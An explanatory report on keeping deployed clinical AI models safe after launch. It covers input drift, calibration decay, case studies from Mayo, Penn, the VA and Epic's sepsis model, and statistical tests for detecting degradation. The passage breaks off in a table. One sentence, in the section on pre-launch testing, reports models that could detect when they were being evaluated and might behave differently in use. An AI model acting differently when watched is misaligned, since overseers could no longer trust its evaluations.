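# Maintenance and monitoring capacity as a precondition for deploying AI in institutions

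## What does keeping an AI system safe after launch involve?

Maintaining an AI system means keeping it accurate, available and safe for as long as an institution relies on it. Hospitals, government agencies and school systems use AI systems to estimate risks, sort cases and draft text. Each system is built around a model, a mathematical function fitted to past data. The model often stays unchanged after launch, while the people, records, software and rules around it keep changing. A system that passed its tests can therefore become unsafe later even if no one changes it.

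### A score that lost an input

In 2018 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, began running a model named Control Tower on every inpatient at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota. The model uses 126 inputs, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate which patients are likely to need palliative care, the specialist relief of symptoms in serious illness. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault that arose when Mayo's clinicians adopted a new laboratory code for troponin, a blood protein that signals heart damage. The new code was not in the model's training data, so the model did not receive results filed under it. The model kept producing scores, while the team's monitoring charts showed what looked like a gradual decline in troponin testing. In July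 2021 the team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old input, without changing the model.

Clinical software can miss a test's move to a new code without raising an alarm, because it has to tolerate missing values. Few patients have every test, and more than 90% of the laboratory and vital-sign values were missing from the intensive-care records studied in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019). Developers commonly write a rule for filling the blanks, such as carrying the last value forward or using an average, and such a rule treats a test that has moved to a new code just like a test that nobody ordered. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls the result "silent performance degradation". Replacing the records software can do the same to every input at once. When Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston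 replaced its intensive-care records system in 2008, the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, and the codes for all the other measurements changed too.

The fault at Mayo was in the system around the model, which includes the data feeds, the code that prepares the inputs, the screen on which a clinician reads the score and the routine for acting on it. Faust and colleagues print a sample of 14 errors logged from 2019 to 2023, with causes such as database refreshes, server reboots, an expired certificate and changed file formats. The log probably understates the model's own errors, since the team could not record whether its predictions came true.

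Mayo built Control Tower itself, so the people who noticed the fading input also had access to the code. Many institutions buy their AI systems instead. The deployer is the institution that uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system; the vendor is the company that supplies the model or the product containing it. Both can share the work of setting up a system. For the sepsis model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the vendor set the design and the list of inputs, while hospital staff matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters. Presumably the hospital would have been responsible for finding a changed laboratory code, and the vendor for fixing a flaw in the design.

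### Four tasks, and what they take

The work after launch consists of monitoring, updating, incident response and decommissioning.

Monitoring is any measurement of an AI system in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it about that broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards agency NIST. At Stanford Health Care, Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, ask whether the software is running and its surroundings are unchanged, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Their monitoring plans specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they must do.

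Updating covers every deliberate change to a system, and Mayo's repair was about the smallest kind. If the data are sound but the model no longer fits them, a team may recalibrate the model, which adjusts only the risks it outputs, or retrain it, which refits the whole model on newer data. If the change makes matters worse, a rollback restores the earlier version. Updates cannot make up for every loss of data. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, on a risk model for leukaemia patients, notes that if two of a model's five inputs go missing, retraining on the remaining three is unlikely to help.

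Incident response covers the time between noticing a failure and fixing it. Mayo's team used a yellow alert to warn clinicians that scores might be out of date, and let them decide whether to use the scores. For a fault such as a missing input, the team used a red alert to tell clinicians to stop using the tool until it was fixed. An input that fades slowly doesn't fit neatly into either category. Stopping is safe only if there is a fallback, a way to do the work without the system.

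Decommissioning takes a system out of service for good. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (2024) says this involves telling the people concerned, finding a replacement, archiving data and disposing of what is left. There is reason to plan for it at launch because, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, some models can be expected to have a limited life, either because they deteriorate beyond repair or because clinical practice makes them obsolete.

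An institution's maintenance capacity is the staff, data, authority, money and contract rights that let it do these things year after year. At Mayo, four people took monthly turns at monitoring and checked the charts on Mondays and Thursdays, for five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. This takes little time, but it requires four people who can interpret a shifted distribution. Monitoring also requires data on later outcomes as well as inputs, but even Mayo's team set aside its planned feed showing which patients actually received palliative care as other work arrived. Staffing depends on money. When the pandemic led to furloughs in the IT department, repairs that normally took a day took up to a week. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) judges that most health systems do not yet have the staff or funds for comprehensive monitoring.

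Authority is the power to act on monitoring results, up to switching the system off. According to IHI, some organisations give each model three joint owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Looser arrangements seem more common. Most of the institutions and research groups interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* monitored ad hoc, and one chief medical informatics officer recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything".

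When an institution gets a model from a vendor, its ability to maintain that model depends partly on the contract. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that a licence may forbid the deployer to recalibrate or retrain the model, and that vendors may not document their training methods in enough detail for anyone else to try. A hospital in that position can see that a model is getting worse, pause it and report the problem, but cannot fix it.

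### Three forms of drift

Drift is change over time in a model's inputs (X), in how common the outcome (Y) is, or in the relationship between X and Y.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the frequency with which each input value occurs. Control Tower's fading troponin is an example.

Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, while P(X|Y), what cases with a given outcome look like, stays the same. Influenza, for example, becomes more common every winter, but its cases look the same. The effect on an unchanged model is easy to underestimate. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that receives 100 cases, 10 of them abnormal. It flags 5 of the abnormal cases and 10 of the 90 normal ones, so one alarm in three is right. If the abnormality becomes about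 half as common, 10 cases in 190, and the classifier behaves as before, it flags 5 abnormal cases and 20 of the 180 normal ones, so only one alarm in five is right.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given the inputs X. For example, if radiologists revise their view of which marks on an image indicate disease, the correct answer for the same image can change.

A single change can affect a model in more than one way. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto switched to a more sensitive troponin test during a silent trial of its early warning system, CHARTwatch, in which clinicians did not see the system's scores. The new test changed both the troponin values the model received and what a given value meant for the patient. The CHARTwatch team rescaled the values in the code that runs before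 the model.

### Ranking, risk and the wait for answers

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether drift has done damage. The classifier in the example above gets 85 of its first 100 cases right but misses half the abnormal ones. A program that answered "normal" every time would get 90 right.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one case with the outcome and one without in which the case with the outcome has the higher score. Suppose two patients who deteriorated had scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who did not had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In a retrospective test by Nestor and colleagues, Boston's 2008 change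 of codes lowered the AUROC of one type of model by as much as 0.29.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the outcome. Two numbers summarise the fit. Turn each risk into odds (20% is 1 to 4), take the logarithm, and find the line that best links prediction to outcome:

observed log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

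The ideal is an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the true odds are double the stated ones. A stated risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) then means a true risk of 33% (odds of 1 to 2), and a stated 50% means a true 67%. If the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, the predictions are too extreme, so the true risk is 25% when the stated risk is 10%, and 75% when it is 90%. Neither fault changes how patients are ranked, so neither affects AUROC. But a hospital that treats only patients with a stated risk above 30% would miss those whose stated risk is 20% and true risk is 33%.

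Both measures need ground-truth labels, the correct answers that predictions are later checked against. Label delay is the time until those labels arrive. The model in *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, for example, predicts cancer patients' emergency visits within 30 days. If a data feed broke on 1 March, the outcomes for that day's predictions would be complete on 31 March, and those for the whole month on 30 April. For the leukaemia model the delay is two years. Until labels arrive, a deployer has telemetry, which is operating data such as missing inputs, delays, errors and volume of use. Mayo, which had no labels, monitored the distributions of its inputs and scores. These distributions can show that something has changed, but not whether the scores are still right.

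### What a test before launch can establish

Developers usually test a model on part of their data that they held back from training. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that the result predicts performance in use only if future cases resemble the collected ones. Testing on data from a later period or another hospital weakens this assumption but doesn't remove it. Nestor and colleagues measured how much relying on it can inflate a model's score. One type of model had an AUROC of 0.82 when they shuffled the records of all years together, but averaged 0.76 when they trained it on earlier years and tested it on later ones.

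A model's test results depend on how the institution uses it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that predicts suicidal behaviour, and in its first year a typical month had one true case for every 19 patients flagged. After the hospital extended the model to a much broader group of patients in February 2021, the figure was one in 136. Davis and colleagues found that it was still one in 22 among the original group. The earlier result was right for those patients but did not apply to the broader group.

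Systems that generate text add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. Rao and colleagues also cite models that could detect when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Even so, a decline in performance is not inevitable. The hospital using CHARTwatch kept measuring it after launch and found an AUROC of 0.76 over its first 19 months in service, compared with 0.79 before launch.

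### An old problem in software

Programmers have long known that running software costs more than writing it would suggest. According to Rao and colleagues, by 2008 they were coalescing around DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole cycle of development and operation. MLOps later did the same for machine learning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), is the classic statement of the problem for machine learning. It uses the idea of technical debt, in which a shortcut that speeds up a launch is like a loan, and the extra maintenance it causes later is the interest. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning systems are quick to build but commonly incur "massive ongoing maintenance costs", partly because they depend on data and the outside world changes.

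In *The Model Is Not the Product*, Reddi (2026) restates their finding as a proportion, with the model making up roughly 5% of the code. That figure is somewhat dated. Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) observes in its teaching material that off-the-shelf tools now supply much of the infrastructure that teams once wrote themselves. These tools can flag a fading input, but someone still has to trace the problem to the laboratory's change of codes.

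### Capacity as a condition of deployment

If safety after launch depends on this work, then being able to do it may be a condition of launching. In the strong version of this claim, a deployer that lacks maintenance capacity should not deploy, however well the model did in testing. In the weak version, it may deploy, but only for fewer people, for a shorter time or in lower-stakes decisions.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for health AI systems whose performance nobody can monitor. Under such a clause, a system's licence would last only a short period before the system had to pass validation again. The paper also calls for a plan for safely removing a system if it fails or loses technical support, for instance because the vendor goes out of business.

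Neither form requires the deployer to employ everyone itself. Davis and colleagues raise the possibility that small organisations could monitor and update models jointly through health information exchanges, the networks over which providers share records. A deployer lacks capacity, as the term is used here, when it has no dependable access to the people, data and powers that the four tasks require.

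A rural hospital might have no data scientist, no such partner and a vendor's sepsis score whose licence forbids changes. The strong form of the precondition would have the hospital leave the score switched off. The weak form might let it try the score on one ward for six months, with nurses keeping up their usual checks, and then revalidate it or stop using it. The two forms differ on whether a small, short deployment can be safe enough when nobody on site can tell how well the model is doing.

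## How much do deployed models get worse, and why?

Clinical models often lose accuracy after launch, but the loss ranges from almost nothing over several years to a serious decline within months. In the 2026 study that warned of "silent performance degradation", Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each. Nobody altered the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time, and Kopanitsa excluded any system that staff had retrained, so the results describe models that were not updated.

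### Four unchanged systems

System A estimated the risk that an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D used CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. Together they made about 1.8 million predictions, two thirds of them by System A. Kopanitsa compared each system's validation results from before launch with its results in the first six months of use and in the period after that.

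| System | AUROC, validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope, validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (imaging) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

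All four systems got worse on both AUROC and calibration slope, though by very different amounts. System C's AUROC fell by 0.02, which could be chance, while System D's fell by 0.07. The calibration slopes of Systems A and B both fell by 0.30.

System A's calibration intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If its slope and intercept describe a single line, as in the calibration equation given earlier, a stated risk of 80% came to mean a true risk of about 65%, and a stated 50% meant about 41%. Low risks were understated, with a stated 5% meaning about 8%. Ward staff worked from a list of patients whose scores had passed a fixed threshold, and after a shift like this, the same threshold corresponds to a different level of risk.

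Some of the loss probably occurred at launch. In Kopanitsa's analysis, the average slope was already 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months of use, compared with 0.11 over six months and 0.14 over nine. Davis and colleagues point out that moving from stored records to live ones can affect performance, because it changes how inputs are mapped and when data become available. For example, a laboratory result in the stored record may not have arrived when a live model runs. The further fall after the first six months is better evidence of decay, since both figures come from live use.

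### Why calibration failed first

If better care halves every patient's risk of deteriorating, the model's predicted risks will be twice what they should be, but AUROC barely changes because the same patients are still most at risk. AUROC falls only when something changes how the model ranks patients, for instance by affecting some patients' scores more than others'. This may have happened to System D, where the software sometimes extracted incomplete measurements from a scan.

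Systems A and B fit the pattern of calibration failing first. In their first six months, their calibration slopes were clearly below the validation values, while AUROC had changed by only 0.01. The evidence from the other two systems is weaker, because their early slopes were within the margin of error and System D had already lost 0.03 of AUROC. The two measures are also on different scales, so a fall of 0.11 in slope can't be compared directly with a fall of 0.02 in AUROC.

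Part of the decline may also have a less worrying explanation. If clinicians respond to a high score from System A and keep the patient out of intensive care, the records show a predicted event that never happened. Enough of these successes would make the model appear to overestimate the risk for its highest-risk patients, which lowers the slope just as decay would. Kopanitsa raises this problem, known as label feedback, but does not model it.

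### Late and missing inputs

Kopanitsa compared the falling slopes with changes in the data and in the patients. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the slope. The figure was 0.35 for late data and 0.05 for changes in patient demographics, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In System D, the strongest link was with changes in which inputs were available. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, the operating data explained a further 21 to 28% of the variation in slope, and patient characteristics a further 5 to 7%.

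The kind of data that went missing in Systems A and B helps to explain this. It was mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not finished. Unlike a patient's age, which is nearly always on file, these inputs describe the patient's present condition and may arrive after the model runs. The model then has to score the patient without them, so a late result does the same damage as a missing one.

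The patients also seem to have changed little. The share of System A's cases with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and a factor that hardly varies cannot explain much of a decline. Demographics might well matter more at a hospital that merged with another or opened a new specialty.

These are only associations, and two things that both worsen over two years will correlate even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa adjusted for the passage of time and checked that the operating data changed before calibration did, but the pooled analysis still covers only four systems and fewer than 100 monthly observations. All four systems are anonymous and belong to one organisation, so outsiders cannot match a decline to a known change in software or routine. Kopanitsa describes the work as a conceptual and methodological contribution and warns against treating its rates of decline as universal.

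### Where the figure of 91% comes from

A much broader test, done in simulation, produced a figure that is easy to misread. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, took 32 datasets covering the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the share prices of 11 companies. They trained four standard types of model on each, which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on the year of data before a random launch date and tested it on data from some time afterwards. They then divided the later error by the error at launch:

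relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at launch

A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the error has doubled. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 of these deployments and reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

That is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will fail. None of the 128 models was in use, and 104 of them predicted flight delays or share prices. Nobody retrained them, though an institution might. Degradation can also mean much less than failure. Vela and colleagues set no minimum rise in error for a pair to count as degraded, and a clinic could probably still use a waiting-time forecast slightly worse than at launch. The test was lenient in one respect, because they chose only datasets without abrupt changes, which would have excluded a changed laboratory code like the one at Mayo.

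The simulation is more useful for understanding why models get worse. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple regression model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Decay therefore depends on the model as well as the data, so a deployer can't infer how much accuracy a model has lost from how much the data has drifted.

Studies disagree about which type of model holds up best over time. In 2017, Sharon Davis, who also led the Vanderbilt study, and other colleagues published a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They built the models using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but all the models increasingly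 overestimated risk as the injury became less common, falling from 7.7% of patients to 6.2%. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, reports that the calibration of random forests (which combine many decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than that of regressions. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions that found the opposite. The regression's calibration slope stayed near 1 on later data, while the slopes of the tree-based models were between 0.88 and 0.93.

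### What the pandemic did to two models in use

Within weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people used hospitals, and two American health systems have published reports on what happened to models they were running at the time.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses a model called Conversation Connect to estimate the risk that a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. Doctors receive a prompt to consider discussing future care with patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 237,336 appointments from January 2019 to December 2020. The model's false negative rate, the share of true cases it failed to flag, rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in June–December 2020.

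The cause was similar to the one Kopanitsa later described, except that the data were missing because nobody had collected them. Video and telephone appointments rose from almost none to 26.4% of the total, and the share of appointments with no preceding laboratory tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The model's average predicted risk was 14.0% for patients with recent tests and 1.5% for those without. Some of that gap must be real, since doctors order more tests for sicker patients. But the share of appointments that the model rated high-risk fell from 34.7% to 28.2% during the pandemic while overall mortality stayed similar, so the model was rating patients as healthier when they were not.

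The published version of the study, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that overall discrimination and calibration "did not markedly decline". The model can still miss many more cases, because the prompts depend on a single cut-off at 10%, whereas AUROC averages over every possible cut-off. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a similar pattern in models that predict death after surgery, which occurs in about 1% of patients. The trade-off between finding the deaths and avoiding false alarms became far worse, yet the AUROC of one type of model hardly changed.

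The VA's Care Assessment Needs score estimates the risk that a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) tracked the score across 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. The VA treats the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The share of these high-risk veterans who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. This meant 18,288 more false positives, although AUROC was stable.

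Most of this decline comes from the prior probability shift described earlier. The share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, perhaps because people stayed away from hospitals, while the VA's rule still flagged the top tenth. The flags caught about 48% of the true cases in both years. Kolla and colleagues also found that the highest predicted risks no longer matched what happened.

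### Poor from the first day

Monitoring may also uncover errors that have been there since launch, and these can combine with later decline. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, which was 1.4 times the true figure of 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, which was 2.7 times the true figure of 2.8%. A hospital that first checked in 2011 could not have told how much of the error was new.

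The best-known disputed case is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

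Part of the rise was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the patients who remained were sicker. The number of inpatients fell by 35%. If only patients without alerts had left, the number of alerts would have stayed the same and the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14%. Instead, the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right, wrong or a mixture, and the surge doesn't prove that the model had decayed. It was still a sudden change in workload, and even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of staff.

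The evidence that Epic's sepsis model was weak to begin with is stronger. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, its reported AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at Michigan found that it ranked patients correctly by risk just 63% of the time. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Later Michigan work, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), also led researchers to suspect that the model's inputs encode doctors'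 suspicions of sepsis.

All of these flaws can be present from the day a model is deployed. The Epic sepsis model also worked better in some hospitals than in others, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals that set out to explain why. The model may have got worse after deployment too, since Mayo Clinic Platform also cites an analysis by the health news outlet STAT in which the model's predictive value dropped significantly over time.

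Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the main changes were a new recommendation to train the model on a hospital's own data before use and a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts. Both changes address faults in the original design.

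The right remedy depends on whether a model got worse after deployment or was flawed from the start. Retraining on newer data will not help if the labels were always wrong, and a model that never worked locally has no good earlier version to return to. To tell the two cases apart, an institution needs a baseline measured on its own patients in the first weeks of live use, with the same method as every later check. Even then, a change in how the model is used can look like decay, as it did when Vanderbilt extended its suicide-risk model to a broader group of patients.

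### Models that held up

Some models last for years. Davis and colleagues also tracked LACE+, a readmission model that Vanderbilt had calibrated to its own patients, from January 2018 to March 2022. The monthly ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no significant trend for the first two and a half years. In the last year it may have started to fall, which could mean that the model was overestimating risk or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions. Kolla and colleagues recalculated the VA's score for 2016 to 2018 and found no significant drift. Both stable periods were mostly or entirely before the pandemic.

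However, the pandemic did not make every model worse. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* tested a lung cancer model on patients from a later period than its training data. The model had an AUROC of 0.840 on these patients and remained well calibrated without adjustment. It uses only information available at diagnosis, so it may be less affected by changes in hospital routine than a model that depends on the latest vital signs. It is a research model that no clinic was relying on.

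Drift can also make little practical difference. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. AUROC was stable over the years, but the calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted. The researchers used decision curve analysis, which weighs correct flags against false alarms at a range of thresholds, and found that the shift had not affected the models' clinical usefulness. This analysis calculates the value of the predictions on the assumption that clinicians act on them, but the result is still a good reason not to treat every statistically detectable change as a safety problem.

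Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that produce a risk score. Much less is known about how language models' performance changes over time in clinical use. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, researchers trained small language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. One of the better versions had an average F1 score of 0.893 across 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 0.055 between windows (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). With that much variation, one bad quarter would be weak evidence that a model was getting worse.

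### How much harm decay has done

Few studies link a model's decay to harm to patients. Kolla and colleagues noted in 2025 that little earlier research had examined how drift affects decisions and outcomes in routine care. Their own study went further than most by examining a quality measure that the VA uses to track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who were neither hospitalised nor dead within 90 days rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020, so the measure had become a less reliable guide to the care of the sickest veterans. That could misdirect managers, but it is not evidence that any veteran was harmed, and some of those visits may still have been worthwhile. Kopanitsa's study, a year later, did not examine patient outcomes.

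The closest link to patient harm comes from the Penn model. Parikh told KFF Health News that it had failed hundreds of times to prompt doctors to start a conversation with patients who needed one, and that some of those conversations might have prevented unnecessary chemotherapy (*Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*). Such harm is plausible when a reminder tool fails, but the figure counts only missed prompts. Some doctors will have raised the subject without being reminded, and some patients would have chosen the chemotherapy anyway.

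Harm of this sort is hard to measure because researchers would have to know when the scores went wrong and what each clinician would have done with a correct score. A hospital that does not monitor its models has no record of when the scores went wrong.

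## How can an institution tell that a model has degraded?

A deployer can look for degradation in a system's telemetry, in the distributions of its inputs and scores, and in its labels. Telemetry arrives within hours, a change in the inputs shows up within days or weeks, and labels can take months or years. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that labels are often missing while a system is running, so developers use changes in the data as a stand-in for performance.

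### Telemetry

The simplest chart on the Mayo Clinic's monitoring platform shows how many times other software calls the Control Tower model each day, about 80,000 on average. A day with no calls means that a server or a data feed has failed, which is visible on the chart without statistical analysis.

Telemetry is best at catching sudden faults. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls these hard failures and calls a gradual loss of accuracy a soft failure. A single unreadable image or extreme laboratory value, for example, can produce a confident wrong prediction. Telemetry can also give early warning of slower problems, since missing and late data were most closely associated with the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's System A.

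Telemetry cannot detect problems in data that arrives on time and in the right format. If a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, for example, the count of missing inputs stays at zero. Telemetry also cannot detect changes in the patients or in how doctors treat them.

The data are easy to collect because most software already keeps logs, but staff need to know the data feeds well enough to trace a fault, and they need to hear about planned work beforehand. A November 2019 entry in Mayo's error log records downtime that the Control Tower team did not expect because nobody had told them when the servers would reboot.

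### Tests for a change in the inputs

To test whether an input has changed, an analyst compares recent patients with a reference group, such as the training data or the first months of use. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give formulas for eleven tests of this kind. One of the most common is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

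D = max over x of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

Here F₀(x) is the share of reference patients whose value is x or lower, and F₁(x) is the same share among recent patients. Suppose 60% of the reference patients had a heart rate of 90 or lower, but only 48% of recent patients do, and the gap is no wider at any other heart rate. Then D is 0.12. At the usual 5% significance level, the test raises an alarm if D is greater than

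1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁))

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of patients in the two groups. With 100 patients in each group the limit is 0.19, so a gap of 0.12 raises no alarm. With 1,000 in each group the limit is 0.06, and the same gap does. With 80,000 in each, a gap of less than one percentage point is enough. A small clinic can therefore miss a large change, while a big hospital gets alarms about trivial ones. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports the same dependence on sample size for X-rays.

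The formula also assumes that observations are independent. Control Tower's 80,000 daily calls come from the inpatients of two hospitals, so the same patients appear many times. A test that treated each call as a new patient would raise far too many alarms.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks one input at a time. If patients' ages and blood pressures each keep the same distribution, but low blood pressure becomes less common in the young and more common in the old, the test will miss the change. Tests that compare all the inputs at once, such as maximum mean discrepancy, can catch it, but they need more data and make it harder to see what has changed. No input test can detect pure concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs' distribution does not. For example, a new treatment might halve the death rate among patients with the same recorded data.

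This kind of monitoring requires a trained analyst, stored inputs, and a reference period. Mayo's team relied on it because it does not require labels.

### What Mayo's team learned

The platform took six months to build. It compares the last two weeks of data with the training data, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous inputs and a chi-squared test for yes-or-no ones. It also charts each input since launch, because a two-week view hides slow changes. The platform shows how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, so that an analyst can deal first with the changes most likely to matter.

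Calculating the statistics was easier than deciding how to respond to them. Faust and colleagues call deciding how much drift should prompt action one of the more subjective parts of the work, because one analyst might dismiss a 5% shift that another would treat as urgent. The team emailed one another about every shift they noticed and decided together. They considered fixed cut-offs, but setting one for each of the 126 inputs was impractical because the inputs differed so much in importance. They also concluded that an IT department without clinical or statistical knowledge could not monitor the model alone, since no single preset signal identifies these errors.

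Faust and colleagues found that the average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day over two years, a statistically significant trend (P < .001) that they considered functionally small. If the figure is in percentage points, the total rise is about 3.7 points, which may not be small for scores that mostly lie near zero. Without outcome data, nobody could check whether the patients had become sicker or the model had started to overestimate their risk.

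### Performance against labels

When labels are available, the standard tool is a control chart. The deployer plots a performance measure every month and investigates when it crosses a limit, usually three standard errors from its expected value.

Suppose a model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, has fallen from 80% at launch to 70%. In a hospital with 100 true cases a month, the standard error at 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A control chart with its limit three standard errors below the launch value, at 80 − 12 = 68%, alarms in any month when the model flags 67 or fewer of the 100 cases. At a true sensitivity of 70%, the chance of that is 29% a month, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.29, or about three and a half months.

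In a hospital with 10 events a month, the standard error is 12.6 points and the limit is 42%. The alarm goes off only if the model catches four or fewer of the 10 events. The chance of that is 4.7% a month, so the average wait for an alarm is 21 months.

A lower bar for alarms shortens the wait but produces more false ones. A better option is a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations where a control chart judges each month separately. Dolin and colleagues give the formula as

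Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ₀) − k)

where μ₀ is the expected value of x and k is an allowance for chance variation. In this example x is 1 for a missed case and 0 for one the model catches, μ₀ is 0.2, and a sensible k is 0.05, half the change to be detected. Multiplied by four, this becomes a tally that a clerk could keep on paper: add 3 for every missed case, subtract 1 for every case caught, and never go below 0. The table uses an alarm at 27 points.

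| Events a month | Rule for an alarm | Average wait after a fall to 70% | Average time between false alarms at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
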